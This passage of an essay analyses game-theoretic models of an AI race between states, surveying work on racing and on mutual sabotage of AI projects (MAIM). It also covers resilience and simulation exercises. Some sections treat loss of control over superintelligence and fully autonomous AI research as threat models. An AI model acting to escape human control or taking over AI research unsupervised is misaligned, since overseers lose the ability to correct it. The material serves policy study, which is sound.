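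If the rival holds back, racing is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 100 − 200*p*. This is more than the 50 from holding back as long as *p* is below 0.25. If the rival races, racing is worth 50(0.9 − *p*) − 100(*p* + 0.1), or 35 − 150*p*, while holding back is worth −100*p*, so racing is better as long as *p* is below 0.7.

| Risk *p* | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Best choice |
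|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 80 | −10 | 20 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 0.4 | 50 | 20 | −40 | −25 | Do what the rival does |
| 0.8 | 50 | −60 | −80 | −85 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

Below 0.25, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.25 and 0.7, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state gains by being the only one to change course. Above 0.7, each state should hold back even if its rival doesn't.

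The upper threshold is so high because a state that stops alone is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. At a *p* of 0.4, stopping alone reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 50 to 40 percent, and the state gives up its chance of winning. If a second racer added no danger, a state should always race when its rival does, even if catastrophe were almost certain. If a second racer added 0.3 instead of 0.1, holding back while its rival raced would be better for a state once *p* passed 0.1. A government considering stopping alone should therefore ask how much danger its own program adds, as well as how dangerous the whole race is.

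### What each side thinks the other believes

Governments can act only on their estimates of *p*. Suppose the true figure is 0.4, and State A knows this but State B thinks it is 0.1. B will race whatever A does. A expects this and races too, because −25 is better than −40. The chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, and A's more accurate estimate has not reduced it.

Now suppose both states correctly estimate the risk at 0.4, but A thinks B's estimate is 0.1. A expects B to race and so races itself. If B realizes this, it has to race as well. Both states would prefer to stop together, but they race because A has misjudged B's estimate.

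A greater shared fear makes this kind of mistake less likely to matter. When *p* is 0.4, A gains 30 by holding back if B does too, and loses 15 by holding back if B races, so A should hold back unless it thinks the chance that B will race is above about 67 percent. That threshold is about 33 percent when *p* is 0.3 and about 93 percent when *p* is 0.6.

A secret study that alarms one government may therefore have much less effect than a public accident. After a public accident, each government knows that the other has seen it and can watch how the other reacts. If the accident raised both governments' estimates of the risk from 0.2 to 0.4, mutual restraint would become possible, but two states already racing would still need to stop together.

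### RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, makes a similar argument. In its model, two countries each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less effort to reduce risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of developing AGI, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and war.

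When the rival stays at the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less, mutual restraint is also stable. For example, with *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.25, the threshold is *c* = 20.

But mutual acceleration remains stable in this model, however large the shared damage *c* is. Once one country accelerates, both will suffer *c* whatever the other does, so the other would only reduce its own chance of winning by slowing down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "cancellation effect", in which the shared damage drops out of the decision to race. It also describes a "suicide region", in which states race even though they expect to be worse off for it, and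 concludes that warning shots (smaller accidents that reveal the danger) would not stop such a race by themselves.

These results are bleaker than the invented game because they leave out the danger that a second racer adds. Leaving it out seems unrealistic, since two reckless projects can each cause a disaster, and each adds to the pressure on the other to hurry. If a second racer adds even 10 percentage points to the risk, the size of the catastrophe again affects whether a state races. At a *p* of 0.3, a state facing a racing rival would hold back if it rated the catastrophe at worse than −300.

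Abraham and colleagues have both countries lose *c* when the cautious one gets to AGI first. This rules out the outcome many supporters of racing hope for, in which a careful winner prevents the disaster. The model also assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, so it can't represent a frightened government facing a confident one.

In a second version, the countries choose their pace in each round, and AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, they earn ordinary returns from AI. Suppose that, when AGI arrives, accelerating alone would be worth 10 more than restraint. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as the baseline pace earns a country at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the baseline pace has to earn at least 10 more. Restraint is therefore harder to keep up when AGI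 seems close. The baseline pace may also earn less than accelerating, because customers pay for the best models.

The countries could also agree that if either accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. According to Abraham and colleagues, this threat can work if AGI is probably still far off and both countries are better off in the meantime under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration. It also depends on verification, because a country can't punish cheating it doesn't detect.

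### Models in which states choose how careful to be

In older models, competitors always race and choose only how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started this line of work, and the later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues kept its basic structure, in which safety work slows a competitor down. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each team then chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity, and *μ* is how much differences in ability matter compared with taking risks.

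If *μ* and enmity (*e*) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and have a 50 percent chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.2 and have an 80 percent chance. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears, but five teams still have a 60 percent chance of disaster. Better relations may therefore not be enough to remove the risk if many teams are competing.

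The model can't represent bitter enemies who still think extinction would be much worse than defeat, because at the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's victory is exactly as bad for a team as a disaster. Teams in the model also can't drop out of the race.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), added the option of waiting. States in their model can use a risky technology now or learn to make it safer first. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the lagging state uses the risky version only if it catches up. But if they are very hostile and fairly close, the lagging state uses the risky version for a chance to win. In that case, the shared danger falls if the lagging state catches up.

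They also found that making a technology safer can encourage states to use it more recklessly. In the invented game, suppose two states are holding back at a *p* of 0.3, and new research then lowers *p* to 0.2. Racing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 30 percent. Safety research can also save lives, especially if states are already racing, but it becomes dangerous when it makes them confident enough to start.

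Roussel and colleagues went further and allowed a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat, even for bitter enemies. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while one that pauses takes no risk but moves more slowly. They measure the cost of losing control against a safe win, which is worth 1. In a case where the winner takes everything and ability largely decides who wins, their formulas give these results for evenly matched states:

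- below a cost of about 1.6, both race,
- between 1.6 and 8.9, each does what it expects the other to do,
- above 8.9, both pause.

When one state is clearly ahead, the two may choose differently. If the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning at equal effort, it pauses once the cost is above about 1.4, even if its rival races. The follower keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6, because a pausing leader gives it a chance to catch up. A leader's caution can therefore encourage a less fearful follower to keep racing. A state can still win while "pausing", so the term is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium.

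When to slow down also matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies companies that can change speed at any time while safety research steadily raises the level of development that is safe. In one pattern it describes, a follower always races, while a leader goes some distance past the safe level and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Two evenly matched companies both pause if they are slightly past the safe level, but race if they are far past it. In this model, each further step past the safe level adds no more danger than the one before, so slowing down late may achieve little. If states behave similarly, an agreement to hold back would be easier to keep before they had taken large risks.

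### Is a race to superintelligence self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes racing extremely dangerous. A system that could defeat the armies of great powers would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Such an advantage requires very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even if its makers kept control and no rival attacked first, the few people in charge of the system might be able to seize power at home and end the liberal democracy that an American race was meant to defend.

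They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. This matches the middle range of the invented game. The conclusion depends on their assumption that states care most about survival, so winning safely has little appeal of its own. In the game, if a lone winner got 50 instead of 100, racing alone would never be better than mutual restraint, however small the risk. But a government that also wants to dominate its rivals may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

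Holding back can require a lot of trust in a rival. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and it considers a Chinese success as bad as extinction, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to believe that the chance of China building was below 10 percent. If it thought its own chance of losing control was 50 percent, it could hold back even if the chance of China building was just under 50 percent.

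Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be good enough even if it is far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. That is plausible if both governments think the danger is very high. A government that put the risk at 10 percent would need much stronger assurance and might not get it.

The argument about power at home is a good reason for citizens to oppose a race. It may do less to discourage the leaders who decide whether to have one, since they might expect to control the system.

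### Why a state might race anyway

A government may think the danger is small. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent. At a *p* of 0.05, racing alone is worth 90 in the invented game, compared with 50 for mutual restraint. But that result depends on the game valuing a catastrophe at only −100. If a government valued it at −1,000, racing alone would be worth less than mutual restraint at any risk above about 4.5 percent. Two governments could agree on the odds and still disagree about racing if one thinks extinction is only somewhat worse than defeat and the other thinks it is far worse.

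Fearon is skeptical of arguments about superintelligence partly because nobody can say clearly what it would be. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They are right, but ignorance isn't evidence that the risk is large, so a government that wants to race can choose a low estimate that nobody can prove wrong.

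Supporters of racing can also accept that the danger is large but argue that a careful leader is safer than a careless one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could use part of that lead to work on safety. Suppose a rival is certain to race and has a 50 percent chance of losing control if it wins. The leader is certain to win if it races, but has a 30 percent chance of losing control. Racing is then worth 40 to the leader, and holding back is worth −50.

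This is a strong argument if the rival would race anyway. If the rival would hold back, the leader could get 50 without any danger by holding back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a leader that acts on this reasoning may create the careless rival it fears. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, made a related point in TIME in 2023. She imagined a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. One person sprints because he trusts himself to run more carefully than Bob. If Bob also trusts himself more, both will run.

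The leader also needs a large enough lead to slow down, and has to use it to improve safety. Chinese models are about seven months behind on average, so the United States might not be able to slow down for long without losing its lead. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead this way, because it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

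A state could reduce the danger from a careless rival by helping it be more careful instead of racing to beat it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. States have a similar reason to share methods for controlling superintelligent systems, since no state wants its rival to lose control of one. But if better methods also made racing seem safe, states might need to limit the race as well.

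### How American and Chinese officials describe the danger

American officials now talk mostly about winning. Rendall and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promised that the United States would stay ahead of China. He also played down calls to slow AI development, and the New York Times reported that he thought a smart president would be enough to rein in AI. In its 2025 action plan, his administration promised to remove regulatory barriers in order to win the race. In terms of the game, the government seems to believe in the prize of 100 and to put *p* well below 0.25.

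American policy doesn't fully match this language. The administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world would have a strong reason to block those sales.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI. They cite two events from 2023: Biden's order that developers share safety test results with the federal government, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, raised concerns about catastrophic risks. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so that part of the evidence is out of date. American voters seem more worried than their government. In one poll, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe,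 though the poll was by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

The evidence about China is thinner. Rendall and colleagues find that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people and organizations associated with the United States. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, but he doesn't speak for the government. When the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI in September 2026, only the American side called them a dialogue on superintelligence.

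None of this shows what Chinese leaders believe in private, and a government planning a secret race would have every reason to sound uninterested. But these public statements give little support to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which describes both governments as knowing the technology is unsafe and racing out of fear. In public, Trump plays down the danger, and Chinese leaders have shown little interest in the prize.

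If Chinese leaders expect little from superintelligence, they have little reason to race for it now, whatever they think of the risk. American speeches about the winner taking everything could change that by convincing them of the prize but not the danger. American warnings about losing control would probably be more convincing if the United States also accepted some disadvantage itself, for instance by requiring safety tests that delayed its own companies' models.

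## Sabotage threats and resilience as ways to stabilize AI competition

A government that fears its rival will build superintelligence first has options besides trying to win. It could threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close, so that nobody wins. Or it could prepare to withstand whatever the rival builds, so that coming second would not be a disaster. Both strategies borrow from nuclear deterrence, but sabotage threats depend on keeping AI projects open to attack, while resilience depends on protecting them.

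### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a sabotage strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that no great power can tolerate a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone, because the rival could use the system to dominate everyone else or fail to control it and endanger everyone. They conclude that other states will sabotage the project before it succeeds.

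Sabotage could begin with covert operations that spoil a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and end with missiles aimed at data centers. A leader that expects this should see little point in trying for dominance.

For example, a project might cost $100 billion and be worth $400 billion if it succeeds. If rivals have an 80 percent chance of destroying it, its expected return is $80 billion, so a government shouldn't start it. But if the government has already spent $90 billion, it should finish the project, because that would cost only $10 billion more.

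Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a similar objection in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that gives in to the threat loses its program, just as it would in an attack, so it may as well keep going. To stop the project in the example at that late stage, the sabotage would have to do about $88 billion of further damage, perhaps by hitting other data centers.

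Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. Rivals could respond most strongly to the riskiest methods, which would push the state toward safer ones. Protecting its project would also take resources away from research. And if the state ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know that it was determined to proceed. This is reasonable, but a slower and more cautious race is a much weaker result than deterring every state from trying.

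### Can rivals tell when to act?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing problem" because no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems develop their successors without human help. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that such a project might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, it would take months or years, leaving rivals time to act.

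Even if they are right about the timing, outsiders would have trouble telling when a company has crossed the line, because they can't see whether people or AI systems are choosing the experiments inside a data center. A company whose AI systems do 90 percent of its research could go to 95 percent and then 99 without looking any different from outside.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. However, a company that gradually hands its research over to AI may not know that it has crossed a foreign government's red line, whereas anyone who shuts down a country's power grid knows that they are attacking it.

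False alarms would also be common. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has begun fully autonomous research. Intelligence agencies would detect it 90 percent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when nothing was happening. Only about a third of alarms would then be correct. These errors matter far more if the response is a missile strike than if it is to spoil one training run, which might set the victim back a few weeks.

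### How long sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets today. The largest data centers are hard to hide underground because of their size and heat, most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney are less confident that sabotage would succeed, because a government can rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere, and future projects may spread their work over many sites.

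*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives historical examples of sabotage, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) studied 43 rounds of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act out the competition over AI. They similarly concluded that disrupting the chip supply slows AI development but doesn't stop it, and makes relations between the players less stable.

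A delay may be enough, though. If one country is seven months ahead, setting it back by seven months removes its lead. Stealing its model weights can do the same without destroying anything, and is much less likely than a missile strike to start a war. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay notes that such theft is arguably a form of MAIM, because it narrows the gap between countries.

Sabotage probably gets harder once training is finished, because a government can store copies of the model in several places. If an attacker has an 80 percent chance of finding and destroying each copy, it has a 33 percent chance of destroying all of five copies and an 11 percent chance of destroying all of ten. The government would still need chips to run a surviving copy, but it wouldn't have to train the model again. An attacker therefore does best to act before training ends, when it knows least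 about what the model will be able to do.

### Is the threat believable?

Data centers are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Neither host country has nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

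Wildeford and Delaney think the target could deter such an attack. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. This is a serious problem for MAIM. Rivals want to stop superintelligence partly because it might one day defeat nuclear deterrence, but they would have to attack while the leader's nuclear deterrent still worked.

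Covert sabotage is a more believable threat. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it can discourage a project even if the victim never learns who did it. But because the sabotage is secret, a government that expects it may blame a rival when a training run fails from an ordinary software fault. After an anonymous attack, the victim also can't tell which line it crossed.

Some American analysts want the government to prepare for open attacks too. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. It suggests considering military strikes on Chinese data centers, including before China has AGI. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German article, calls the idea a crazy proposal in its headline.

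An exercise might well show that such strikes would be a bad idea, which is a good reason to hold one. CNAS's own analysis already suggests this, because it finds that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. That makes it much harder to justify risking a nuclear war to prevent AGI.

### Why the threat may invite an attack

A leader that expects sabotage can protect its project instead of giving it up. In the earlier example, an extra $50 billion might pay for better security and buried facilities that cut the chance of successful sabotage from 80 to 40 percent. The expected return would rise to $240 billion, above the total cost of $150 billion, so the project would be worth building despite the threat, and the race would continue with the project better protected.

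The rival now has to decide whether to strike before the protection is ready. Suppose it would lose $300 billion if the project succeeded, and it puts the chance of success at 60 percent if it does nothing. Attacking would cost it $100 billion in retaliation and other damage. An attack today would prevent an expected loss of $144 billion, which is more than the attack would cost. Once the project is protected, an attack would prevent an expected loss of only $72 billion, which is less than it would cost. The finished protection would therefore deter the rival, but building it gives the rival a reason to attack before it is finished.

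Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect MAIM to slow both sides down at first. But they warn that if projects became very resistant to hackers and spies, the only threat left would be missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. The leader would also have a reason to hurry, and could skip safety tests, because it might escape the danger by finishing first. In the RAND commentary, Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia.

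Supporters of MAIM would deal with this by keeping projects exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting the projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. The reply to Wildeford and Delaney suggests states might agree to keep their chips in a few large data centers and to share information about where the chips are and how they are being used.

This resembles the ABM Treaty, which left cities exposed to retaliation. But the superpowers kept many of their retaliatory weapons safe in submarines, whereas MAIM leaves exposed what a first strike would destroy. Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, makes this point in a later essay, writing that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of mutual assured destruction. Keeping projects exposed to foreign governments would also make it easier for criminals and terrorists to steal from them.

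Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that states would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM, but with less warning and more confusion. They want rivals to discuss their red lines, agree on an escalation ladder that starts with mild responses, and gradually add inspections.

They have a good point about the alternative, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also suggests that mutual threats of sabotage might be the default. Still, a government that announces a red line stakes its reputation on it and may feel obliged to attack when it would otherwise have waited for better evidence. MAIM would be much safer with agreed lines and reliable inspections, but it would then be close to an ordinary arms control agreement enforced by sabotage. States would need the same kind of verification that makes agreements on AI so difficult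 now.

Countries might also carry out the sabotage instead of only threatening it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. The rivalry becomes less stable when Root adds powerful new weapons, the option of a preemptive strike, or repeated play, although repetition often helps rivals cooperate. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. In this model, the two countries sabotage each other and keep competing, which is worse than the standoff MAIM's supporters expect.

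### Riding out a rival's lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, a co-author of the RAND commentary, propose preparing for advanced AI without trying to win the race or slow it down. They would make American AI companies and their infrastructure harder to disrupt, and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. They want the United States to avoid disaster and keep its options open, however AGI develops.

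Proposals for resilience draw on the steps that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, where secure second-strike capabilities gave each side less to fear from the other's weapons. Similarly, a country that could withstand a rival's lead in AI would have less reason to panic when the rival announced a breakthrough.

To do this, a country would first have to keep its nuclear forces secure. It would also need backup copies of its AI models, spare power supplies, and hospitals and banks that could function during a long cyberattack. The hardest requirement may be countering new weapons fast enough. If a rival introduces an important weapon every 12 months and the country needs six months to counter each one, it is exposed half the time. If faster AI research brings a new weapon every two months and countering each one still takes six, the country faces three uncountered weapons at any time. To be no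 more exposed than before, it would have to counter each one within a month.

A country slightly behind in AI could use its own models to respond faster, especially to cyberattacks. Designing, manufacturing and installing new air defenses in a month would be much harder. Rideout is therefore most convincing if the leader's advantage grows gradually. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review, considers strong recursive improvement the strategy's biggest weakness, because riding out the transition might then only postpone defeat. That may be true, but a country that might lose anyway has good reason to buy time, particularly if its nuclear forces survive.

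According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller would create two new agencies, one to develop responses to AI-enabled threats and another to watch for them. The review finds this contradictory, since they doubt that anyone can tell when a rival is close to AGI but expect to notice its dangerous uses in time. The two positions are easier to reconcile than the review suggests, because an army usually has to test a new drone swarm outdoors, where satellites may see it, while a model can improve inside a data center without leaving visible traces. The objection is much stronger for cyberweapons, which a country can test on its own computers.

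Resilience could also weaken the incentive to build, because it reduces what a country loses by coming second. In the earlier contest between evenly matched rivals, a prize of $400 billion led each to spend $100 billion. If preparations in both countries halved the difference between winning and losing, each would spend $50 billion. If that difference halved only for the United States, it would cut its spending to about $44 billion, but China would still spend about $89 billion. American resilience would therefore do little to reduce China's spending unless it also convinced China that winning was worth less.

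A country may want resilience for its own economic benefit too. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares the AI competition to a marathon as well as a sprint. He expects AI accidents and misuse to keep causing harm, and argues that a country which handles them well could overtake the one that won the initial race. For example, if AI added 5 percent a year to one country's output but accidents took away 3 percent, its output would grow by about 49 percent over 20 years. If a slower rival gained 4 percent a year and lost 1 percent, its output would grow by about 81 percent. This is a strong reason to build resilience even without an agreement, provided the early winner doesn't use its lead to stop everyone else.

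### Mazarr's mutual restraint

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with diplomacy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would coordinate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its data centers and the rest of society. Mazarr calls this combination "Resilient Equilibrium".

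*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) recommends a different kind of restraint. It argues that it is rational for both countries to restrain the development of the most advanced AI, whereas Mazarr mainly wants them to refrain from attacks and would let development continue.

Mazarr's proposal depends on superintelligence arriving through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. A system might excel at programming long before it could transform biology or military strategy, and its discoveries would still need testing and manufacturing. Neither country would then suddenly gain the power to dominate the other. Mazarr expects more trouble from a series of smaller shocks, such as AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure or AI systems that cause harm on their own, which threatening Chinese data centers would do little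 to prevent.

If he is wrong about the pace, his strategy still offers some protection through better intelligence and stronger defenses. But each side would be most tempted to break its promises when it thought it was about to lose everything. Nothing physically prevents a government from breaking such a promise, and Chinese officials would have trouble believing one from Washington while American officials rehearsed strikes on Chinese data centers.

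For now, the two governments don't seem close to that point. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. The two governments should find it easier to exchange promises now than after one of them becomes frightened.

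The investment part of the plan could keep the race going. Both countries can be satisfied if each is content to be up to three months behind, but not if each insists on being three months ahead, in which case both will keep spending more. Mazarr only asks the United States not to fall decisively behind, but leaders who don't know how large a decisive gap is may decide that any gap is too large.

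### Would the preparations look threatening?

The *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that Beijing might see American resilience as preparation for a breakout. How Beijing sees it probably depends on what the United States protects. From outside, a data center fortified to protect a country's AI from sabotage would look the same as one fortified to hide an attempt to build superintelligence.

Backup copies of existing models and better protection for hospitals or water supplies should cause much less alarm. Even these might worry a rival a little, since a country that is safe from cyberattacks can launch them with less fear of similar attacks in return. But the rival would still have nuclear weapons and other ways to retaliate, so it would have little reason to strike first. The United States could therefore begin with protections useful in any accident or attack, and wait to fortify its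 most advanced training projects until it had some agreement on inspections.

Better intelligence could reassure Washington that a Chinese data center is harmless, but the same information could help the US Air Force target the center's power supply. The promise not to attack that Mazarr proposes would be especially useful here, if China believed it.

### What simulation games can show

Nobody has experienced a crisis over AGI, so researchers use games to study how officials might behave. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants respond to an imagined national security crisis with the help of someone playing the national security advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario "Two Moonshots". Players who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage wanted more aggressive responses.

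This fits Frelinger and Mueller's worry that expectations of an overwhelming first-mover advantage make the race dangerous. But it doesn't show that the belief caused the aggression, because people who favor tough policies may be more likely to believe in a decisive advantage. A better test would give a random half of the groups an intelligence report predicting such an advantage and the other half a report casting doubt on it.

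Six games also can't show how likely an attack is. If players would order an attack in 20 percent of games, six games would have a 26 percent chance of including none. American players can also only guess how Chinese leaders would react, and everyone knows that no real war will follow. The games are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. For instance, players might decide to retaliate for sabotage and then realize that they can't tell who did it.

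The table compares the strategies by their likely effects on both kinds of stability.

| Strategy | Incentive to build | Incentive to strike first |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM without inspections | Lower while projects are easy to see and damage, but states may respond by hiding and protecting them | Higher, especially just before a project is finished or protected |
| MAIM with agreed red lines and inspections | Lower if the inspections work | Lower than without inspections, but projects remain exposed to a surprise attack |
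| AGI Rideout | Somewhat lower if both countries become less afraid of coming second | Lower once protections are in place, but possibly higher while a country is fortifying its most advanced projects |
| Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | Mostly unchanged, because both countries keep investing to avoid falling behind | Lower if both believe the promises and expect gradual progress |
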